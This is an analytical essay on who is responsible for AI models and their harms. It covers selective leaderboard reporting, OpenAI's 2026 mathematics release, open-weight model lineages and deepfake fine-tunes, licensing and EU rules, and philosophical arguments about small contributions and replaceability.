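Rankings cause similar trouble, since researchers use them to measure progress and companies use them to advertise. On Chatbot Arena, which academics started in 2023, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins is roughly

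P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million contests between 243 models on Chatbot Arena. It found that the Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

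Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if every test is run honestly. If 27 versions are equally good and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. That would raise the model's apparent chance of beating an equal rival by only about three percentage points, but it could move the model up several places when the leaders are close together.

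Private testing also gave companies more of the visitors' questions to train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30 per cent. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the Arena and had complained that visitors saw its models too rarely. The organisers disputed the analysis. Cohere's stake is a reason to check the figures, but the objection to choosing the best score rests on simple statistics. Medicine had the same problem with companies that published only their successful drug trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered in advance. The journals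 could do this because companies wanted to appear in them, whereas an AI company can advertise its Arena score without publishing in a journal.

### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI added that the model had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but it had not yet published those proofs. The company had approached several leading mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They instead set up an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose members are unpaid and, according to its website, have no power over any company's decisions.

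AGMAI published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians had answered its request for views. The advice restates the norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Someone who prompts a model may be unable to do any of this. The group also asked labs not to use mathematical results as marketing.

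On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 problems. It said it had drawn on the group's advice, and it followed some recommendations more closely than others.

| What the group asked of AI labs | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Used an unreleased model, but said it was working to release it |
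| Put results in a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did so for ten results |
| Publish the time and estimated cost | Estimated compute in hours of ChatGPT Pro use, about three per result on average |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it had given the model about 4,000 problems |
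| Supply computer-checkable proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete ones for 42 per cent of the results |

The count of prompts and checkable proofs comes from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), and the number of problems comes from *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

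The release was an enormous contribution to mathematics. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people can verify them without access to the model. The release is harder to assess as evidence about the model. Outsiders could not run the model on the 4,000 problems, and they can learn little from ten prompts about how OpenAI obtained the other results. The company also measured effort in hours of its premium subscription, which is a more meaningful unit for customers than for scientists.

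Mathematicians had already protested against this mixture of research and publicity in June, in the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Among other things, the declaration objects to companies announcing results through press releases, The Next Web reports. Mathematicians had clear norms and respected people to state them, but they could not enforce them on OpenAI, which needed neither a journal nor a grant. OpenAI still followed part of the advice, which suggests that it placed some value on scientists' approval.

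### DeepSeek's model in a scientific journal

The Chinese company DeepSeek went further in submitting its work to outsiders. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, along with a preprint. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version on 17 September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the supplementary material disclosed R1's training cost for the first time. It was $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model R1 was based on.

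According to the same article, DeepSeek responded to the referees' requests by toning down its human-like descriptions of the model and adding details about the model's safety and the kinds of data used to train it. One referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company had "basically showed its hand". But a critic writing in Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* questioned the peer review itself and called for independent audits and compulsory documentation of data.

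Peer review improved the paper but came too late to affect R1's release. People had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by the time the article appeared. Even if a referee had found a serious danger and *Nature* had rejected the paper, the journal could not have recalled the model.

### What peer review and product law leave out

A frontier lab can choose how to present each piece of work. OpenAI cited competition when it withheld the details of GPT-4, while its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* appeals to "scientific transparency and openness". Both explanations may be sincere, but a company that is free to choose will tend to publish what impresses customers and withhold what helps competitors, and it can defend either decision by citing a respectable tradition.

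Product law does not fill all the gaps that peer review leaves. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, although tests in real-world conditions can still fall under the Act. Once a company sells a model, neither exemption applies, even if the model began as a research project.

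OpenAI's mathematics model was probably exempt in October 2026, since the company had not yet put it on the market. No journal had peer-reviewed the manuscripts either. OpenAI could therefore show publicly what its next product might do before it had been examined under either system.

Companies' internal use of their own models is another difficulty because it is partly research and partly ordinary business, especially when the model writes code for the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that frontier labs use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. California's SB 53 covers some of this use by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of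 any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Mixing science and commerce also has an advantage, because a company that presents its product as science invites people to judge it by scientific standards. Singh and colleagues could test the Arena's ratings, and the referees of DeepSeek's paper could ask about training data. Makers of other products rarely publish their internal tests, so outsiders have less to challenge.

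This scrutiny works best when the evidence is public, as with a Lean proof or downloadable weights. It works much less well for training data and compute, and Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to make companies more open about either. They gave IBM 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history. IBM may have less to hide because it does not compete to build the most capable models, but its score suggests that a company can sell AI while disclosing much more than the frontier labs do.

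## Open-weight models and the spread of authorship

DeepSeek could not have withdrawn R1 once people had downloaded its weights. Anyone who modified the weights became an author of a new model, which others could modify in turn.

Many companies keep their models on their own computers and let customers send requests through an API, a connection between programs. Stanford HAI puts 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in this group. The next most common kind of release was downloadable weights with no restrictions on use.

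The company Hugging Face runs the largest public collection of open-weight models. It held 2.9 million in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), and uploads more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with at least 200 downloads made up less than half of the collection but 97.6 per cent of all downloads. Among the most popular models, the share of downloads going to models from companies fell from 69 per cent in the years up to 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025, while the share going to models from individuals with no listed affiliation rose from 17 to 39 per cent.

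One company's model can have many descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants, in a tree of five generations. The image generator FLUX.1-dev had more direct descendants than any other model. These trees are incomplete, because uploaders don't have to name the model they started from and Hugging Face doesn't check the name they give. More than 60 per cent of its models have no documented parent, though some of these were not built from another model.

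### From developer to user

In August 2024, the German company Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1-dev, a model that turns written descriptions into images. Even at release, the company was not the model's only author, because the model processes descriptions with components that OpenAI and Google had trained earlier.

A fine-tuner can teach the model a painter's style or a particular face. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each original table of weights W alone and trains two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

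W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the fine-tuner trains only 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. The resulting file is small and works only with the original model.

Someone else may merge several fine-tuned models by taking a weighted average of their weights, or compress a model to run on cheaper hardware by storing each number less precisely. Three groups that specialise in such repackaging accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. A hosting site then distributes the files, an application builder may put the model into a product, and a user asks it for an image.

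| Who | What they add | What they can foresee | What they can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Most of the ability | Kinds of misuse, but not particular victims | Later versions, but no copy that someone already has |
| Fine-tuner | A narrower purpose | Often the exact use | Further downloads of their own upload |
| Merger or compressor | A mixture, or a version that more people can run | Wider access, but little about its use | Further downloads of their own upload |
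| Hosting site | Storage, search and an audience | The purpose of uploads with revealing names or descriptions | Downloads from its own site |
| Application builder | An interface, and perhaps filters | What its customers are likely to request | Requests, accounts and the whole application |
| User | The request | The particular image and whom it could hurt | The image, until they share it |

People near the end of the chain can usually foresee a particular harm better than the original developer can, but the developer makes the decision that affects the most people. A user with a suitable computer can also run the model without an application builder, and so avoid any filters the builder would have added. The problem of many hands is worse here than in the government offices Thompson described, because these people have no common employer and may never have heard of one another.

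Information about a model also gets lost as people modify it. A model card is a document that describes a model and its risks. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 per cent of derivatives' cards contained phrases indicating that software had written them. Someone who modifies a model after several others have may therefore know little about it.

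Tracing a model's ancestry is becoming easier. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares samples of a model's weights with those of known models. In a small test, it identified the correct parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates. It can also estimate the proportions of the models combined in a merged model, in one case to within 0.011 of the published proportions. The tool cannot detect whether a model was trained on another model's answers, and its makers do not claim that it would catch every deliberate disguise. It also does not identify the people who made a model, and an uploader may use a false name.

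### GPT-2 and the attempt to release slowly

A company that offers a model only through an API can refuse requests, close accounts or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can do none of this. If the developer deletes the original file, every copy still works, and anyone who has one can upload it again. The developer can therefore exercise restraint only before release.

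In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. It released a version less than a tenth of the size instead. Several researchers complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and preventing others from checking its work. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, which gave it and its research partners time to look for misuse at each stage.

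In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 model and would publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to. He still doubted that the model was very dangerous, but thought researchers should get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before a more dangerous one appeared. In August two recent master's graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version. They had adapted another research group's published code and put the computing cost at about $50,000. They argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text.

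OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the delay was unnecessary or that it had helped, and there is no way to tell which. The episode does show that someone whom OpenAI neither employed nor funded could be persuaded to follow a norm of restraint. But OpenAI needed everyone able to copy the model to hold back, just as Szilard had needed Joliot to, and two people who disagreed were enough to end its control after six months.

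### Models for making deepfakes

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted downloadable models for making deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, it found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. The tag is a slightly loose measure, but most of these models were for making realistic pictures of a named person. Some of those people were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

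One of the 2,804 uploaders had posted 975 models, while about half had posted just one. Visitors had tipped the uploaders roughly $1,500 in total, so tips can't have been most uploaders' main motive. Four fifths of the models used LoRA, and some uploaders reported training with as few as 20 photographs.

The team also hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular versions of Flux (the family that includes FLUX.1-dev) and Stable Diffusion, an older family of open-weight image models.

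| Original model | Deepfake versions on Hugging Face | Deepfake versions on Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

About 96 per cent of the deepfake models in the study depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that any of the women had consented. Many of the models' names, tags and descriptions suggested sexual use. The study does not show how many images people made or how many were sexual, because the researchers chose not to run the models and nobody can observe what users do at home.

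Thompson's questions about each person's contribution and alternatives help determine who is the author of such an image. The user who makes a sexual image of a woman without her consent has the clearest responsibility. The fine-tuner is almost as clearly responsible, having chosen her, collected her photographs and offered strangers a tool for depicting her. Neither could have done this so easily without Black Forest Labs, which also made a great many harmless images possible.

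Black Forest Labs could have foreseen that people would use its model to make deepfakes, though not whom they would depict. By August 2024 Civitai already had thousands of deepfake models built on Stable Diffusion, and uploads jumped that month. Hawkins and colleagues note that developers of open models cannot completely prevent deepfakes because fine-tuning works so well. This makes the decision to release the weights more important. The case for blaming the Microsoft researchers who introduced LoRA in 2021 is much weaker, since they were trying to adapt language models with fewer computing resources.

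The hosting sites could see more than the developers could. Hugging Face's rules banned content published without the consent of the people in it, but the site seems to have waited for complaints. Civitai's rules banned suggestive pictures of real people on the site itself, so a model that could make such pictures could still be allowed if its sample pictures were not suggestive. Hosts can enforce a rule when they try, as Civitai did when it screened for models designed to make realistic images of children, and the study found none.

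In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai cited new laws and pressure from payment processors. The processors had no part in making the models, but Civitai could not easily do business without them. Users then copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number the Oxford team had counted on Civitai. Others may circulate privately. The ban could not destroy existing copies, but it probably made many of the models harder to find.

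### Licences that restrict use

Some developers try to control later use of their models through licence conditions. Behavioural-use clauses forbid uses such as harassment, deception or breaking the law. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined about 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face and found such clauses in 12 per cent of the licences. Another 61.5 per cent were ordinary open-source licences, which do not restrict what people use the software for.

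The most popular models are only somewhat more restrictive. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 21 per cent of the 500 models most downloaded in January 2026 referred to an acceptable use policy. Some developers undermine their own policies. Alibaba, for example, has one for its Qwen models, but their model cards don't mention it, and most of these models have a licence that grants everyone broad rights.

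A developer who wanted to enforce restrictions would face several difficulties:

- Most licences rely on copyright, which may not cover weights, since a computer produced them and no person wrote them.
- People who download a model may never have agreed to its terms.
- The developer usually cannot see what they do with it.
- Those who pass a model on need not enforce the restrictions, and the original developer may be unable to sue the next person in the chain, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024).

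*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that many restrictions in AI companies' terms of use are probably unenforceable, and that lawmakers should regulate misuse directly instead of relying on those terms.

Many developers ignore the terms of model licences. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into about 136,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the links between a model and a project, the project had replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one. Projects that used models with behavioural-use clauses kept that type of licence only 0.4 per cent of the time. These figures may exaggerate the number of violations, because some programmers probably meant their licence to cover only their own code. Large organisations also neglect simple formalities. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*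 (2026) examined 462 models and datasets that well-known organisations had labelled with permissive licences, and found that only seven included both the licence text and a copyright notice.

A policy that nobody enforces may still influence people who want to behave well. It shows them what the developer considers misuse, much as a professional code does. But it will not deter someone who intends to harass a stranger.

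### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and publishing a summary of its training data. The law therefore needs a rule for when someone who changes a model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms, a modifier becomes a provider if the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original:

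C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the change. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

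Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to cross the compute threshold. One tutorial that Hawkins and colleagues cite advertises LoRA training in 15 minutes. A good consumer graphics card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 10¹⁷ in that time, which is less than 1/300,000 of even the lower fallback threshold.

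Most fine-tuning is harmless, so the rule sensibly spares hobbyists and small companies a lot of paperwork. But compute is a poor measure of how much a change affects people, and the rule almost never reaches the fine-tuners in the Oxford study. Other laws deal with the images. In May 2025, for instance, the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. But a file of weights is not an image, so the person who uploads the model may escape both kinds of law.

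### The case for openness and the House chairs' report

Open weights let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission, and keep examining the same version after the company has moved on to another. Bin Adil and Aamir could not have built their tool without open weights. But outsiders cannot tell from the weights what data a developer used. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, the share of downloads that were of models with available training data fell from 79 per cent in 2022 to about 39 per cent in 2025.

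Open weights can also spread power. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of open-model downloads before late 2022, and for far less by 2025. Concentration then began to rise again, with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together taking 14 per cent of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that closed models still account for 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue, so open weights have done much less to spread power in the AI market as a whole.

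The benefit to ordinary users is clearer. The median model that people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, few enough to run on a laptop. A clinic can use such a model without sending patients' records to another company. No supplier can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, which helps the clinic but frustrates victims of deepfakes.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that its main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies chose these models because they were cheap, adaptable and good. The committees' report compares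 the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace. It argues that models are harder to find than equipment, because someone can download, adapt and rename a model, then put it into another product without disclosing its origin.

The chairs have a political interest in competition with China, but the gaps in Hugging Face's family trees support their point about tracing. Their evidence on hacking is more worrying. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. OpenAI had gained about as much time by holding back GPT-2, but much less was at stake.

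The report combines an objection to Chinese influence with an objection to releasing dangerous abilities. An American open-weight model with the same hacking skills would be just as useful to criminals, yet the chairs want the United States to build competitive open-weight models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would also promote American open-weight models. A general ban on publishing weights might face a constitutional challenge, because American courts have treated some publication of code as protected speech.

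Two of the chairs' other proposals would apply to application builders: an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Application builders are probably the easiest people in the chain to regulate, since they have customers, contracts and a choice of models. But such rules would not affect people who use a model directly for crime. The report describes break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a freely available hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

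## Small contributions and the claim that someone else would do it

Almost everyone in the chain behind a deepfake could say that their part was too small to matter. Most could add that if they had refused, someone else would have done the work instead. People throughout machine learning use both excuses, often together, but the first is about the size of a contribution and the second is about what would have happened without it.

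Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, so he could hardly call his contribution small. Yet in May 2023 he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (reported in Fortune, 2023). A student who records a rare language, by contrast, adds very little to a speech model, but perhaps nobody else would have made the recordings.

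### Parts too small to notice

In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. Each villager has a plate of 100 baked beans, and each bandit eats one plateful. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers end up as hungry as the week before, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" because no villager could notice the loss of one bean (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

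Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's harm as a fraction of the total, one lunch, instead of as zero. He also warned of a "size illusion", as the course notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explain. A donor to famine relief who cannot end the famine may wrongly conclude that the gift helps nobody. A researcher who points out that one paper won't decide the future of AI may be making the same mistake.

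The chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is about such errors. One is ignoring very small chances. Suppose each component of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing catastrophically. With many reactors and many components, the world would soon run that risk a million times, so an engineer would be mistaken to dismiss it.

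Another mistake is to ignore effects that nobody can perceive. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each used to have one victim and turn that victim's switch a thousand times. Each turn increased the pain imperceptibly, but a thousand turns made it severe. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

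Parfit thought that each torturer still acts just as wrongly. He believed that pain can increase by amounts too small to notice, but he preferred to rest the case on a claim fewer people would dispute, that each torturer knowingly belongs to a group that causes great suffering. The word "knowingly" matters for research because somebody who published a method for recognising images in 1995 had much less idea of what others were building than somebody who joins a frontier lab today.

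Unlike torture, research usually does some good. A researcher who accepts Parfit's argument that tiny harms count therefore has to add up the tiny benefits as well as the harms.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, found it hard to believe in an increase in pain that the victim can't feel. He argued that many supposedly negligible acts are really small chances of doing something large. A butcher doesn't order a new chicken for every one he sells. Suppose he orders a crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. Then 24 of every 25 purchases change nothing, and one leads to the raising and killing of 25 more birds. A customer who can't tell which purchase this is should expect to cause

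(1/25) × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

which is the same as if the butcher ordered them singly. Something similar may happen when a company funds a larger training run because small experiments have improved enough. Most of the improvements leave the decision alone, but one of them tips it.

Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) rejects this reply, arguing that supply chains have slack, so a customer may have good reason to think that their chance of affecting production is far below the average. A company racing a rival may similarly have already fixed its release date, so one more small improvement would be unlikely to change it. Nefsky (2011) objects to Kagan that in some cases no single act triggers the harm. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a post on Richard Yetter Chappell's blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, answers that such cases are always misdescribed,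 because either many acts each make a very small difference or a few make a large one.

Nefsky's objection is strongest where the harm is a sensation that gradually worsens. The effects of research are usually less gradual, because a team either uses a method in its model or doesn't. Kagan's reasoning therefore fits research fairly well, provided we don't assume that each contributor's chance of making a difference is exactly one divided by the number of contributors. A researcher who contributed little may deserve only a small share of the blame, but a small contribution rarely removes blame entirely.

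### When someone else would have done it

Even if small effects count, a person who would have been fully replaced can still claim to have had no effect. Glover's example was a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that another chemist will take if you turn it down. He accepted that taking the job would not be wrong if refusing it made no difference to anything. But he thought people tend to overlook the side effects of refusing, which can include encouraging others to refuse.

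A resignation at Anthropic in September 2026 had side effects of this kind. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, left with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Anthropic could presumably fill the post. But according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company had to respond in public, and Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, backed Coxon's comments and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

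Parfit gives some support to the excuse that someone else would do it, because what others will do clearly matters to what you should do. If you can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and you know that somebody else will certainly save the life, you should save the arm. Yet Parfit also describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed. Neither shot makes a difference to whether the victim dies, so if we judged each act only by its own effects, nobody would have done anything wrong. Parfit answers that they act wrongly because together they kill the victim.

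Philosophers call the shooting a case of overdetermination, because more than one sufficient cause is actually operating. It resembles a race in which several labs build the same dangerous capability. A lone researcher whom other applicants could replace is in a different position, because those applicants have not done anything yet. Parfit's answer fits this case less well, and much depends on whether there really are applicants who would take the job.

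### What multiple discoveries show

The best general evidence that someone else would do the work is that scientists often discover the same thing independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including calculus and natural selection. Robert Merton, another sociologist, analysed 264 in 1961. He argued that even discoveries made by one person would usually have been made by a second, if the second had not given up when the first published.

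Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested in 1963 that chance alone could produce this pattern. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples, some apples will have several hands on them.

| Discoverers, or hands on an apple | Merton's cases | Apples Price would expect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |

The fit is good, except that Merton also had 11 discoveries with six or more claimants, which the model almost never produces. For any one picker, the chance that somebody else has hold of the same apple is

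1 − (999/1000)^999 ≈ 63%

On this model, about three in eight discoverers would have had no replacement at the time. The exact figure is unreliable because real discoveries are not equally easy to reach, but it puts replacement some way short of the certainty that the excuse requires.

Multiple discovery can make a result look inevitable, but it is also little evidence of how long the result might be delayed. Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists went without them for 34 years, until three botanists independently arrived at them around 1900.

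Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for machine learning, but examples are easy to find. Two groups introduced the variational autoencoder, a model that learns to generate data such as images, within about a month of each other in the winter of 2013 to 2014. Several people worked out versions of backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, before Hinton and two colleagues made it famous in 1986. His excuse is a good one for that contribution, but it is weaker for the decades he kept working on neural networks while most of the field had lost interest, because far fewer people were ready to do that.

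People who say that someone else would do the work seldom check whether that is true. Joliot feared that rivals would overtake him in 1939, when only one other group was doing his experiment. Others copied GPT-2 within six months, which shows that replacement can be quick, though it is easier to reproduce an announced result than to find it. To test the excuse, a researcher would have to ask how many others could do the work, how much later they would finish, and whether they would be more or less careful.

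### An hour each from 10,000 researchers

Suppose that 10,000 researchers are working towards a dangerous capability, and that any one of them could delay it by an hour by leaving. An hour hardly seems enough to justify giving up a career. But if everybody left, nobody would remain to finish the work, so the delay would be longer than the sum of the separate delays, which is 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

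A simple model shows how the two figures come apart. Let N equally productive researchers need a time T to finish. If k of them leave and no outsider steps in, the work takes T × N/(N − k), so the delay is

D(k) = T × k/(N − k)

With N = 10,000, a single departure costs an hour if T is 9,999 hours.

| Researchers who leave | Sum of their separate delays | Delay if they leave together |
|---|---|---|
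| 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 6½ weeks |
| 5,000 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 9,000 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 14 months | No end date |

Hiring widens the difference between the effect of one departure and the effect of many. If the labs could find 1,000 qualified outsiders, the first 1,000 departures would set them back by little more than the time it takes to hand over the work, and later ones would set them back much more. A researcher who asks "What if I left?" is estimating the effect of a departure when replacements are easiest to find. OpenAI could have replaced any one of the 700 employees who threatened to leave in November 2023, but not all of them, and their threat helped bring Altman back.

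Adding up the difference each person makes can also give too high a total when everyone is indispensable. In one of Parfit's cases, four people must stand on a platform to raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. If any of them stays away, all the miners die, so each person makes a difference of 100 lives and the total is 400, though there are only 100 miners. If a fifth person joins them, nobody makes any difference and the total falls to zero, yet the miners still survive. The total is too low in this way when people can stand in for one another, as most employees of a large lab can.

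The numbers in the example are invented, and a long delay would postpone any benefits of the capability as well as its dangers. But the example shows why someone who correctly believes that leaving on their own would achieve almost nothing shouldn't end their reasoning there. Parfit held that someone who has chosen the best act available to them individually should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and whether they could persuade its members to do so.

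A conditional promise, in which each person agrees to stop only if the others do, is one way to persuade a group. Parfit noted that large groups rarely achieve unanimity, but a pledge could avoid the need for it by taking effect once, say, half the staff of the leading labs had signed. The July 2026 statement on slowing AI contained no such promise, although its signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

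### Kutz on taking part

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz offers a way to hold people accountable without measuring what difference they made. He discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which the Allies used more than a thousand planes. The firestorm would have been much the same without any one of the crews, but Kutz holds each airman accountable for the destruction because each intentionally did his part in a joint project.

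By this standard, the staff of a frontier lab are accountable for the model they build together, even if the company could easily have replaced them. The standard applies less clearly to an academic whose published method the lab later used, because that person never meant to take part in the lab's project.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that people can't decide what to do next by appealing to participation alone. In her example, adapted from Parfit, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man no more than a drop. If I doubt that my pint would help, saying that I would be doing my part in relieving their thirst doesn't resolve my doubt, because a useless act doesn't seem to be a part of relieving it. And if the point is only to express solidarity,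 I could hold up a banner instead and keep the water.

Nefsky herself proposes that an act can help to bring about a result without deciding it. A researcher's refusal could then be useful as one of many, even if it delays nothing by itself. Her criticism does less damage to Kutz's account of blame, since the airmen knew they had taken part.

### The argument for staying at the front

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more eager chemist will take the job and advance the work faster. Williams thought that a theory on which George should simply accept misses something about how people relate to their own convictions.

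Frontier labs make an argument much like the case for George accepting the job. In a 2015 email that later emerged in a lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that year. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Futurism reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down, but that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs.

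The argument holds only if others would build the technology at about the same time anyway, the company is more careful than whoever would take its place, and its presence does not speed up the race by enough to cancel the benefit. The third condition is the least secure, because the laboratory in Williams's example had one post to fill, whereas AI companies can create new posts. People who thought it safer to do the work themselves turned one leading lab into three, and each new company gave the others another reason to hurry.

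Every lab can argue that if it didn't do the work, a less careful lab would. Several labs may each be more careful than the next newcomer would be, but they can't each be more careful than all the others.

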